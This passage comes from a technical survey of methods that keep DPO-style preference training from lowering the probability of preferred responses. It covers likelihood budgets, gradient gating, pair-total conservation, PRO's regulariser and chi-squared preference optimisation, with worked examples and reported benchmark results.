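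Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee, but the formula implies one. The DPO loss is never negative and the total loss starts at 0.693, so as long as the average training loss is no higher than it was at the start, the average drop in log-probability beyond the budget can't exceed 0.693/λ. With λ = 1 and a budget of 4, the preferred responses in the training data can lose at most 4.7 log units on average. This limits displacement but doesn't guarantee the quality of the answers.

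The case for a budget comes from experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues plotted the win rates of many checkpoints against the log-probability of the preferred responses. Win rates rose as the log-probability fell, then declined as it fell further, the same hump that Rafailov and colleagues found with Pythia. DPO-Positive with λ = 5 prevented any fall, but the model then ordered considerably fewer pairs correctly than under DPO. (Chen and colleagues don't multiply λ by β, so their value of 5 is equivalent to 50 in the formula above when β is 0.1.)

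The main test used five answers per UltraFeedback prompt, sampled from the model being trained. Llama-3.1-70B picked the best of the five through successive comparisons. Mixtral-8x7B judged the final models, so the win rates below aren't comparable with those from GPT-4 judges.

| Test | DPO | DPO with a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 80.5% | 79.3% |
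| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 71.8% | 71.5% |

The budget made almost no difference to the best achievable win rate, but it let models reach a given win rate with a smaller fall in the preferred responses' probability, and it made results vary less across training settings.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that regularised methods often do worse than unregularised ones, but their results are mixed. CPO, whose supervised term is always active, won 79.7% on AlpacaEval with Llama, well above DPO, but only 48.6% with Mistral, well below DPO.

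Some falls in the preferred response's probability are probably harmless. A preferred response is one wording among many, and a model that learns to give the same answer in other words will make that wording less likely. In Song and colleagues' example of three responses along a line, the fall is part of an improvement. But in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the lost probability went to harmful answers.

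No hinge on the preferred response can separate these cases, because it measures how much probability that response lost, not which response gained it. In Razin and colleagues' one-token runs, the harmless fall of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 is 3.5 log units, and the harmful fall of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 is 4.4. A budget of 4 log units would permit the first fall and penalise only the last 0.4 units of the second, while a budget strict enough to prevent the second would also prevent the first. This favours Razin and colleagues' remedy of removing pairs whose responses are too similar, which at least targets the cause.

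### Penalising the longer gradient

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, look for a warning sign that appears before the preferred response has lost anything. Without a supervised term, a small DPO step on one pair lowers the preferred response's probability only when ⟨∇_w, ∇_l⟩ exceeds ‖∇_w‖², where ∇_w and ∇_l are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities. An inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the preferred response can't lose probability if its gradient is at least as long as the rejected one's. Jian and colleagues penalise the opposite case with a hinge:

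max(0, ‖∇_l‖ − ‖∇_w‖)

This guarantee holds only for a single small step on a single pair, and only if the penalty has brought the hinge to zero. The paper's explanation also doesn't match its formula. According to the text, ∇_w should be no longer than ∇_l so that the rejected response can't gain probability, but the formula pushes the other way and protects the preferred response.

A second claimed result, that DPO always changes the preferred response's probability more favourably than the rejected one's, is wrong as stated. Suppose the preferred response has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.1, and their log-probability gradients point in the same direction with lengths 1 and 2 respectively. A small DPO step then lowers the preferred response's probability 2.5 times as much as the rejected one's. The claim holds for log-probabilities, which is why the margin grows.

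The gradient hinge is one part of a bilevel method, meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another. The outer problem is DPO and the inner one is supervised training. The full loss is

L = L_DPO + λ · [L_SFT(θ, φ) − min over φ′ of L_SFT(θ, φ′)] + γ · max(0, ‖∇_l‖ − ‖∇_w‖)

Here φ is the model's main weights and θ is a small set of added weights, called adapters, that specialise in preferences. L_SFT is the supervised loss on good responses. The middle term measures how much better the main weights could fit those responses, given the current adapters. Finding the true minimum at every step would take too much computation, so the algorithm trains a copy of the main weights for one supervised step and uses the copy's loss instead.

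Jian and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K after supervised training on correct solutions from a larger reasoning model.

| Model | Supervised training only | Followed by DPO | Followed by the bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.3% | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |

On general prompts from UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B won 55.3% of comparisons after the bilevel method and 50.5% after DPO according to one judge, and 51.0% and 48.1% according to another. The gradient hinge probably contributed little to these gains, because accuracy hardly changed across the tested values of γ. The method's continued supervised training is a more likely cause. The GSM8K runs also used a learning rate about three times as high for the bilevel method as for DPO, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

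### Weakening the push on the rejected response

The alternative to pushing the preferred response back up is to stop pushing the rejected one down so hard. Cho and colleagues do this in Bounded-DPO by replacing the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ π_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l|x)

The mixture never drops below (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l|x), however small π_θ(y_l|x) becomes, so suppressing the rejected response can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. Cho and colleagues use this to prove that the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ times its original probability, provided there is only one pair and every step reduces its loss. With λ = 0.5 in the three-response example, B's probability can't fall below 0.15, which rules out P2. Unlike DPO-Positive's limit, this limit doesn't loosen as the rejected response loses probability. In real training,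 the average loss can improve while the loss on some pairs gets worse, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the limit for every pair. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3% with Bounded-DPO and 72.7% with DPO, in one run each.

*ACPO*, short for Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization, dates from March 2026 and targets models that answer questions about images. In these models, the two responses often share many correct words about what the picture shows, so suppressing the rejected response may also suppress the correct description. Write r_w and r_l for β times the two log-ratios. The loss is

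L = −log σ(r_w − α r_l), with α = [r_w − δ(|y_w| + |y_l|)] / r_l

where |y| is a response's length in tokens. Training treats α as a constant in each update and limits it to between 0 and 1, or 0.3 and 0.95 in the experiments. Suppose r_w is 10, r_l is −20, the responses have 200 tokens in total and δ is 0.1. The target margin is then 20 and the actual one is 30, so α is 0.5 and the downward push is half as strong as the upward one.

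This explanation is doubtful because, at a target of 20, the sigmoid has already reduced both pushes to about two billionths of β, so halving one of them has almost no effect. For long responses, α may matter more early in training. If the rejected response has gained some probability and the preferred one is still short of the target, the formula gives a negative α, which the limits used in the experiments raise to 0.3. The downward push is then weak while the rejected response is becoming more likely, which could let both responses gain probability.

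The experiments used InternVL3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, with about 320,000 private preference pairs. GPT-4o wrote many of the preferred image descriptions with full access to the picture, while a weaker model wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without access to the picture.

| Test of the 14-billion-parameter model | Before training | DPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, detecting objects that aren't there | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.22 |
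| MM-IFEval, following instructions | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.570 |

The smaller model's POPE score also fell from 88.80 to 86.85 under DPO, but rose to 89.32 under ACPO. Without the asymmetric scaling, the larger model's score was the same as under DPO. The evidence is only experimental, since the paper's gradient analysis does not bound how far the preferred response's probability can fall.

ACPO's training curves also show a limitation of DPO-Positive. While r_w settled near +10 under ACPO, it ended near +2 under DPO, so the average preferred response was still more likely after DPO training than under the reference model. DPO-Positive's hinge would therefore have been zero on a typical pair, even though DPO had made the model worse at recognising what was in the picture.

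Gradient-Gated DPO, which Mouiche and Bahi published in May 2026, weakens the downward push when the rejected response is already improbable. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of y_w − q · log-ratio of y_l]), with q = σ(50 · (s − τ))

Here s is either the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities or their 10th percentile. The gate q is a constant in each update. With the geometric mean and τ = 0.10, q is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.50 when s is 0.10 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. The 10th-percentile version uses τ = 0.005, so its gate cannot fall below 0.44.

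The gate multiplies the downward push by q, so a small step raises the preferred response's probability whenever ‖∇_w‖² exceeds q⟨∇_w, ∇_l⟩. If the inner product is 1.5 times ‖∇_w‖², any q below 0.67 is enough. The gate also makes the bracket smaller when the rejected response has lost probability, so the upward push fades later. Mouiche and Bahi derive both effects for a single small step, but they do not prove convergence or a lower bound on the preferred response's probability.

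The method was tested on four models, from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, with two preference datasets. The preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The results for Pythia-410M on the helpfulness and harmlessness data were as follows:

| Method | Change in margin | Change in preferred responses | Change in unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
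| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated, geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated, lowest tenth | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Cal-DPO adds squared penalties that pull each log-ratio towards a fixed target, positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one. It did nearly as well as the gate here, so controlling individual log-ratios may matter more than the method used to control them. The need for any remedy also varied by model and dataset. Under DPO, LLaMA-7B's preferred responses lost only 0.06 log units on one dataset and gained 1.13 on the other, while Qwen1.5-7B's lost 6.24 on the first.

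Mouiche and Bahi interpret the smaller fall in the probability of unrelated text as a sign of healthier training. But that category includes shuffled words and other nonsense, which should have low probability under a good model, so the measure can't show whether useful answers kept their probability.

The direct evidence on quality is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared gated and ungated models on 30 prompts, choosing whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated model won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in all 32 comparisons, but these reused the same few prompts, and a win rate from 30 prompts has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Many answers from both kinds of model were repetitive or incoherent. In one case, GPT-5.4 preferred the ungated model's answer, which repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times, because the gated model's answer was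 off topic.

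## Terms that account for responses outside the pair

DPO's loss does not change when the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same factor. As Cho and colleagues point out, responses outside the data must then gain the probability that the pair loses. Under P2, C gains the 0.56 that A and B lose in total.

### Conserving the pair's total

The direct remedy is to penalise changes in the pair's total probability. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, start from a constraint:

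φ(π_θ(y_w|x)) + φ(π_θ(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x))

where φ is any increasing function. They assume soft labels, so that the best margin is positive but finite. If the constraint holds exactly, they prove, the best policy makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely than before. With a positive margin, if the rejected response gained probability, the preferred one would gain too and the left side would be too large. If the preferred response lost probability, the left side would be too small.

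In the three-response example, a 77% label with β = 1 makes B 2.5 times as likely as A. With φ(x) = x, the probabilities of A and B still sum to 0.7, and P1 is the only policy that satisfies both this sum and the ratio. With φ(x) = log x, their product stays at 0.12 instead, which gives probabilities of 0.22 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.23 for C.

In practice, C-3DPO adds a penalty for breaking the constraint, so the guarantee no longer holds. Im and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in N-DPO (2026), but replace each response's probability with its length-normalised value π̄(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The loss is

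L = L_DPO + λ · (log [(π̄_θ(y_w|x) + π̄_θ(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x))])²

and the DPO part uses length-normalised probabilities as well. If A, B and C are single tokens, normalisation changes nothing. The squared logarithm is then 0 at P1 and 2.59 at P2, before λ multiplies it.

Normalisation matters a great deal for longer answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of e^(−200) and the rejected one e^(−203). The preferred response already has 95% of the pair's total, so if the total can't change, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.05. If the two probabilities were swapped, it could rise by 3.05. A penalty on the raw total therefore almost prevents the probability of the more probable response, which is often simply the shorter one, from rising. Geometric means avoid this problem because they are of similar size at any length, but they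 are not probabilities of whole responses. Two 200-token answers might have geometric means of 0.37 and 0.33, which add up to 0.7, although the model would almost never produce either one. Conserving that sum therefore does little to constrain how much probability the other responses have.

Asadi and colleagues found that the logarithmic version of their penalty won more comparisons against DPO than the raw total did. They trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. But both versions used λ = 0.0002, and at the same λ the logarithmic penalty is usually much stronger. If two equally likely responses lose 20 and 40 log units, the logarithmic penalty adds 0.72 to the loss, while the raw total adds 0.09. This extra strength may explain why the logarithmic version won more often.

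Im and colleagues also add their penalty to SimPO, whose loss is

−log σ(β log [π̄_θ(y_w|x) / π̄_θ(y_l|x)] − βγ)

where γ is a required gap between the two responses. The result, N-SimPO, gives up one of SimPO's conveniences, because the penalty needs probabilities from a reference model and SimPO does not.

The penalty doesn't limit the margin in either method. If A's probability goes to zero and B's rises to 0.7, the total hasn't changed, so the penalty is zero while the margin is infinite. N-DPO, like DPO, has no optimum on a single pair with a hard label.

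### Effects on individual tokens

Write P_θ for the sum of the two geometric means and P_ref for its value under the reference model. The penalty's gradient with respect to a response's average token log-probability is

2λ · log(P_θ / P_ref) · π̄_θ(y|x) / P_θ

A training step raises the log-probability of every token in both the chosen and the rejected response if the total has fallen, and lowers it if the total has risen. Only the DPO part of the loss distinguishes the two responses.

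Im and colleagues argue that the least likely tokens dominate this gradient, because each token contributes ∇π/π, and dividing by a tiny probability gives a large number. Unlikely tokens do get larger gradients, but these are bounded because ∇π in a softmax shrinks along with π. The length of the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores never exceeds about 1.4. A one-in-ten-million token gets a gradient roughly 20 times as large as a token with a probability of 95%, but only about twice as large as one with a probability of 50%. DPO's own gradient has the same property, which may be why its largest changes also fall on a few tokens.

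They measured how concentrated those changes are by comparing token log-ratios after DPO and N-DPO on tens of thousands of tokens. They counted log-ratios below −2 as outliers, or only the lowest 5% if more than 5% fell below −2.

| | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, N-DPO | OLMo-7B, DPO | OLMo-7B, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio per token | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| Share of tokens that are outliers | 4.9% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
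| Average log-ratio of outliers | −4.1 | −6.0 | −5.9 | −4.5 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −40.3 | −57.4 | −27.9 |

Under DPO, the outliers make up less than 5% of the tokens but account for 68% of the net fall in both models, calculated by multiplying their number by their average change. Many are line breaks, commas and words such as "the", so a model that assigns them less probability may be changing its layout or phrasing more than its meaning.

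The table gives less support to the claim that N-DPO reduces displacement. It did in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where most of the improvement came from the lowest tokens. But the average token lost more probability under N-DPO than under DPO in both Mistral and OLMo, and in Mistral the outliers also fell further. The N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times as high, which may have moved the models further. SimPO and N-SimPO are easier to compare on Mistral because they used the same learning rate and β. The average log-ratio there was −0.93 without the penalty and −0.81 with it, a modest improvement.

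The chosen settings also make the penalty weak. Suppose two 200-token responses have geometric means of 0.37 and 0.33, and the log-probability of the preferred one has fallen by 20 and that of the rejected one by 40. DPO's push on the preferred response is then about 300 times as strong as the penalty's with the settings for Llama (β = 3, λ = 0.025), and about 30 times as strong with those for Mistral (β = 1, λ = 0.1). The penalty can still matter when the two responses are so similar that DPO's pushes largely cancel.

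Im and colleagues tested the penalty's contribution by setting λ to zero, which leaves length-normalised DPO. Length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores dropped by 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. In the main evaluation, N-DPO beat DPO by 3.3 points on Llama, so length normalisation probably accounts for most of that gain.

### When the total should change

The argument for conserving the total relies on the partition function, the number that cancels in DPO's derivation. In the version of *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning* on Apple's research site, Im, Danieli and colleagues argue that the partition function should stay at one during training because a transformer's probabilities always sum to one. But it stays at one whatever the model learns, because normalisation constrains the sum over all responses. That gives no reason to fix the sum over two of them. Under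 P2, for example, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.1 and 0.86, which sum to one just as those under P1 do.

At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the pair's total probability stays the same when the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model is the same for the pair as for all responses, which roughly means that the unseen responses are as good as the judged ones. Suppose that β is 1, A has a reward of 0, B has 1.2, and C's reward is unknown. If C's reward is −3, the optimal policy gives A and B 99% of the probability and incurs a penalty of 0.12 before weighting. If it is 3, they get only 19% and the penalty is 1.72. Their total stays at 70% only if C's reward is about 0.69.

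Leaving C's probability alone would prevent P2, and it is a cautious default when nothing is known about C. But a language model has some information about C, because responses share features. A conserved total would block the improvement in Song and colleagues' example of three responses along a line. Asadi and colleagues similarly noticed that the best models in their experiments usually gave some unseen answers a higher probability than before, and they suggest studying which answers these are.

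Another problem is that the penalty singles out P1 only because the example has one pair. If the data contain all three comparisons among A, B and C, conserving A + B, A + C and B + C fixes every probability at its starting value. With more pairs per prompt, the penalty therefore becomes a general pull towards the reference model, which discourages improvements as well as mistakes.

The logarithmic version has this bias even with one pair per prompt. When both responses are sampled from the reference model, their average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref‖π_θ), so conserving the sum of log-ratios on every pair would keep the policy equal to the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument from the same identity that DPO must make preferred responses less likely. This conclusion does not follow, because the average covers preferred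 and rejected responses together. Under P1 the average is −0.12, yet the preferred response has gained probability.

### Splitting the DPO loss in two

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, also start from the fact that DPO's loss does not change when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount. They call this likelihood underdetermination, and they look for the regulariser that the loss should already contain instead of choosing a quantity to conserve.

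Take two responses, let p be the share of judges who prefer the first, and write u for β times the margin. The DPO loss, averaged over the judges, is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

The difference between log σ(u) and log σ(−u) is exactly u, so this equals

−(p − ½) u − ½ [log σ(u) + log σ(−u)]

Guo and colleagues call the first part the optimiser. Only this part uses the judges' verdicts, and it rewards a larger margin in favour of the response that most of them prefer. The second part, a regulariser, equals log 2 when u is zero and grows as u moves away from zero in either direction.

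Now add up the loss over every pair of possible responses. Let μ be the distribution that produced the data, count each pair once, and weight it by μ(y)μ(y′). The optimiser terms for each response combine into

−β Σ_y μ(y) · (w(y) − ½) · log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where w(y) is y's average chance of winning, as in IPO. The optimiser therefore needs only a score for each response, and the responses needn't come in pairs. After subtracting the constant log 2 from each pair, the regulariser becomes

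R = Σ over pairs of μ(y) μ(y′) · log cosh(u/2)

where cosh(t) = (e^t + e^(−t))/2. No verdict appears in it, so developers could compute it for any pair, judged or not.

Standard DPO estimates both the optimiser and the regulariser from the judged pairs. The optimiser depends on the verdicts, so it can only be estimated from judged pairs, but restricting the regulariser to them drops most of its terms. In the three-response example with β = 1 and uniform weights, each pair has a weight of 1/9, and the values of log cosh(u/2) are as follows:

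| Pair | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| A and C | 0.059 | 1.019 |
| B and C | 0.032 | 0.493 |
| Weighted total, R | 0.029 | 0.187 |

The full regulariser is more than six times as large at P2 as at P1. DPO keeps only the comparison of A and B, which has the same value at both. A large enough dataset would cover the other comparisons, but a typical preference dataset has only one pair per prompt.

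### Restoring the missing comparisons

Guo and colleagues conclude that restoring the complete regulariser removes the underdetermination. If the regulariser includes every pair, the loss depends on the differences between all the log-ratios. With three responses, two of these differences are independent, and the remaining common shift is fixed because probabilities must sum to one. The loss is also strictly convex in these differences, so at most one policy can minimise it.

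Suppose the judges compared only A and B, and the regulariser gives all three pairs the same weight as that comparison. The loss is then lowest at about 0.17 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.27 for C. Unlike N-DPO, this loss has a finite optimum even though the only label is hard.

Restoring the regulariser for an unjudged pair involving C amounts to assuming a 50–50 verdict on that pair, because when judges split evenly, the optimiser vanishes and only the regulariser remains in the DPO loss. Each assumed tie holds the two responses' log-ratios together, and with equal weights C's log-ratio ends halfway between those of A and B. This assumption is milder than a fixed total, because a real comparison involving C would add its own optimiser term and could move C's log-ratio up or down.

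Close to the reference model, R behaves much like a KL penalty. For small u, log cosh(u/2) is about u²/8, so R is about β²/8 times the variance of the log-ratios under μ. The KL divergence is about half their variance under the reference model, so if μ is the reference model, R is about β²/4 times the KL divergence. This quadratic approximation is the squared penalty that Tang and colleagues found in DPO, but averaged over all pairs instead of the judged ones.

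R no longer resembles the KL divergence when the trained model is further from the reference model. Suppose the trained model gives half its probability to a response that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, and every other response keeps half its original probability. The KL divergence is 6.2. With μ equal to the reference model and β = 1, R is only about 0.000006, because the rare response has almost no weight under μ and all the other log-ratios are equal. Even the complete regulariser would barely penalise this kind of drift without samples from the trained model.

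### The hyper response

Nobody can evaluate R over all possible answers to a prompt. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) approximates it by treating all the responses outside the pair as one, which Guo and colleagues call the hyper response, H. Its probability is whatever the pair leaves over:

π(H|x) = 1 − π(y_w|x) − π(y_l|x)

Write r_w, r_l and r_H for β times the log-ratios of the preferred response, the rejected response and H. With equal weights and constants dropped, the pairwise loss is

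L = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + log cosh((r_w − r_H)/2) + log cosh((r_l − r_H)/2)

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, which already contains the regulariser for the judged pair. In the three-response example, H is C, so the loss is 0.354 for P1 and 1.774 for P2.

Pooling also helps with the one-in-a-million response. If the judged responses are two of the ordinary ones that lost half their probability, r_w and r_l are both −0.69 while r_H is close to zero. The two added terms then total 0.12, far more than R, because H has the same weight as either judged response instead of a weight based on how often its members appear in the data. The drawback of pooling is that the loss doesn't change if a model replaces good unseen answers with nonsense while keeping the pair's probabilities fixed, because the probability that moves between unseen responses stays inside H.

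An optimum exists only if the regulariser keeps the optimiser from driving the margin u to infinity. At large u, the regulariser log cosh(u/2) grows at a rate of ½, and the optimiser for a hard label falls at the same rate. When the regulariser covers only the judged pair, as in DPO, the two rates cancel and the margin can grow without limit.

The comparisons with H at least double the regulariser's growth, because the gap between r_w and r_H plus the gap between r_l and r_H is at least as large as the gap between r_w and r_l. If α multiplies the whole regulariser, the example has an optimum whenever α is above ½. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently large α guarantees an optimum.

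α therefore restrains a unanimous verdict, which β cannot do in ordinary DPO. In the example with β = 1, PRO's best margin is 1.51 when α is 1 and 0.69 when α is 2. The second setting gives 0.28 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.30 for C. Once α has made the optimum finite, β rescales it much as in IPO, so with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the best margin would be about 15 if the two responses could move freely.

For real answers, the hyper response almost disappears from the calculation. If both judged responses have probabilities near e^(−200), H's probability differs from one only around the 87th decimal place, before and after training. Its log-ratio is effectively zero, and Guo and colleagues set r_H to zero in all their experiments. The loss becomes

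L = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + log cosh(r_w/2) + log cosh(r_l/2)

which no longer refers to any response outside the pair. What remains is a symmetric pull on each judged response's log-ratio towards zero. It resembles Cal-DPO's squared penalties, but with a target of zero for both responses.

The simplification matters in the example, where C is a large part of the distribution. The loss is still 0.354 at P1 but falls from 1.774 to 0.960 at P2, and the best policy moves to 0.19 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.17 for C. The simplified term still prevents P2, because P2 requires both judged responses to lose probability and the term resists this. Unlike the supervised term, it also resists a large gain by the preferred response, but it resists harmless losses from rewording too.

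### Single ratings and unbalanced labels

PRO needs only one score per response, so it can use feedback that has no pairs. For example, chat users may give an answer a thumbs up or down, or rate it out of ten, without seeing another answer to the same prompt. DPO can't compute its margin from such data because the margin compares two responses to the same prompt.

Real feedback of this kind can be very unbalanced. Guo and colleagues (2025) tested PRO on pairwise, binary and scalar feedback, including binary labels at a ratio of 1:100, and found that it consistently outperformed existing methods on all three. The experiments used the simplified loss, so they test the pull on individual log-ratios but not the exact hyper response.

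A simplified case suggests why the regulariser should help with unbalanced labels. Let a thumbs up count as a win rate of one and a thumbs down as a win rate of zero, set r_H to zero, and suppose that each response has its own adjustable log-ratio. The loss for a response with a thumbs down is then

½ r + α log cosh(r/2)

With α = 2, the regularised loss for a rejected response is lowest at r = −1.10, regardless of how many other responses are rejected. Without the regulariser, the loss keeps falling as r goes to minus infinity, so training on many rejected responses would lower r for all of them without limit. However, because responses share the model's parameters, many small downward pushes can still add up on wording that the responses have in common.

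### Robot actions

The simplification is exact for robots, because their actions vary continuously. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies PRO to models that take camera images and an instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. Any two exact movements occupy zero volume in the space of possible movements, so the rest always have a total probability of one and r_H is zero. As with video models, *FlowPRO* uses the squared error in turning noise into an action as a proxy for the action's negative log-probability.

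To create the training pairs, an operator rewinds the robot to an earlier position after a mistake and demonstrates the right movement by remote control. The failed movement is the rejected response and the correction is the preferred one. Many states along the way have only a correct action, which Wu and colleagues enter as both the preferred and the rejected response. The margin is then always zero, and DPO's push towards the preferred response cancels its push away from the rejected one. The regulariser still acts because it doesn't depend on which response is preferred. Wu and colleagues also add a supervised term that trains the model towards the correct action.

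On these identical pairs, the supervised term raises r while the regulariser pulls it back towards zero. If λ_PRO and λ_SFT are the weights of the two losses, the pushes balance when

tanh(r/2) = 2 λ_SFT / (β λ_PRO)

The left side never reaches one, so there is no balance point if the right side is one or more. In that case, the regulariser only slows the drift from the reference model. It grows linearly at large r, which limits the strength of its pull, and a steady push above that limit keeps the drift going.

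Wu and colleagues tested FlowPRO on four tasks for a two-armed robot, including inserting a USB plug and packing a pencil case. They trained each method three times and ran 100 trials per trained model. FlowPRO had a higher success rate on every task than the four alternatives, which included imitation of corrections and preference learning over whole trajectories. Its lead reflects the supervised term and a procedure that constructs a correct action for each state on a failed path, as well as the regulariser. Ablations on the packaging task indicate that both the supervised term and the regulariser contributed.

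## Replacing KL with a chi-squared divergence

The remedies described so far keep the log-ratio as their measure of drift and add to it or reshape the loss around it, but Huang and colleagues change the measure. They argue that a KL penalty, even when computed in full, is too weak to keep a model away from responses that the data barely cover.

### How fast the two penalties grow

Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that log z is the log-ratio. The KL divergence averages log z over the model's own responses. The chi-squared divergence is

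χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · (z − 1)²

which works out to (M − 1)/2, where M is the average of z over the model's own responses. One penalty therefore averages log z and the other averages z.

In the three-response example the choice hardly matters. The chi-squared divergence is 0.117 for P1 and 0.751 for P2, compared with 0.117 and 0.704 for KL, because none of the three responses is rare. The two penalties separate when a model moves half its probability onto one response that the reference model almost never gives:

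| Reference probability of the response | KL | Chi-squared | Possible reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 1.6 | 12 | 0.05 |
| One in a million | 6.2 | 125,000 | 5 |
| One in a billion | 9.7 | 125 million | 158 |

The last column shows the largest average error possible on the new model's responses if developers have estimated the reward with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the reference model's responses. An estimate can be very wrong about a response that the reference model gives one time in a million and still be accurate on average. The average error can then be large for a new model that gives this response half the time.

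Chi-squared tracks this risk because of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The average error on the new model's responses equals the average of z · |error| on the reference model's responses, and

average of z · |error| ≤ √(average of z²) · √(average of error²) = √M · 0.01

The last step holds because averaging z² over the reference model's responses is the same as averaging z over the new model's. KL is a much weaker indicator of the possible error. When the favoured response becomes a thousand times rarer, KL increases by only 3.5, while the possible error is multiplied by 32.

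### Pessimism

Liu and colleagues' game between a policy and an opponent is one way to be pessimistic about uncertain rewards. A simpler way is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward before comparing answers. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 0.80 that could be off by 0.30, and another has 0.78 that could be off by 0.02. A learner that maximises the estimate picks the first answer, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower ends, 0.50 and 0.76, and picks the second.

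This works for whole policies if the allowance is always at least as large as the possible overestimate, give or take a small constant. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, the possible overestimate is √M · ε, and for any positive β

√M · ε ≤ βM/2 + ε²/(2β)

βM/2 equals β times the chi-squared divergence plus a constant. Subtracting that penalty therefore offsets the overestimate for every policy, except for a fixed remainder of at most ε²/(2β). No multiple of the KL divergence can do the same, because M can grow exponentially while KL grows linearly.

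### From log z to z + log z

Huang and colleagues' main method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), skips the reward model in the same way as DPO. They also analyse an alternative in which developers train a reward model and then maximise its score minus a chi-squared penalty.

Both KL and chi-squared are f-divergences, which have the form Σ π_ref f(z). If a policy maximises average reward minus β times such a divergence, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. So r(x, y) − β f′(z) must be equal for all responses that have positive probability, which gives

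r(x, y) = β f′(z) + a constant for each prompt

For KL, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, and the formula becomes the one from DPO's derivation. For chi-squared, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1. Huang and colleagues add the two divergences together, so f′(z) = z + log z. The constant for each prompt cancels between the two responses as before, and the loss is

L = −log σ(β · [(z_w + log z_w) − (z_l + log z_l)])

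The full method also clips the quantity inside the sigmoid to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. In code, the change from DPO is about one line.

Chi-squared alone would provide the pessimism, but the reward formula needs the KL part. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. Under pure chi-squared, the formula requires the two values of z to differ by 10, but they must average 1, so they can differ by at most 2. The optimal policy therefore gives the second response zero probability, and the formula recovers a reward difference of 0.2 instead of 1. With the KL part, log z falls without limit as z approaches zero, so the second response keeps a probability of about 0.03% and the formula recovers the correct difference. The theory barely changes if the KL part is given any positive weight γ up to 1,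 as in z + γ log z.

The mixed optimum raises the probability of rare, high-reward responses far less than the KL-regularised optimum does. Suppose a very rare response has a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the rare response's probability by about 22,000, whereas the mixed optimum multiplies it by about 9. In general, the multiple grows like exp(R/β) under KL and only like 1 + R/β under the mixture. This limit also applies when the rare response really is excellent, so the model may miss an improvement in exchange for a lower risk of disaster.

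### What the extra term does to a pair

With β = 1 and no clipping, the χPO loss is 0.089 for P1 and 0.213 for P2, whereas the DPO loss is the same for both. P2 is still the exact optimum for some reward function, but C's reward must now exceed B's by 4.69, compared with 2.15 under DPO.

The loss still allows probability to shift towards C. A policy with probabilities of 0.021 for A, 0.119 for B and 0.86 for C has almost the same loss as P1, because the further drop in A's probability offsets the drop in B's. On this single pair, the loss still approaches zero as A's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to C.

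A training step moves the parameters along

g · [(1 + z_w) ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − (1 + z_l) ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

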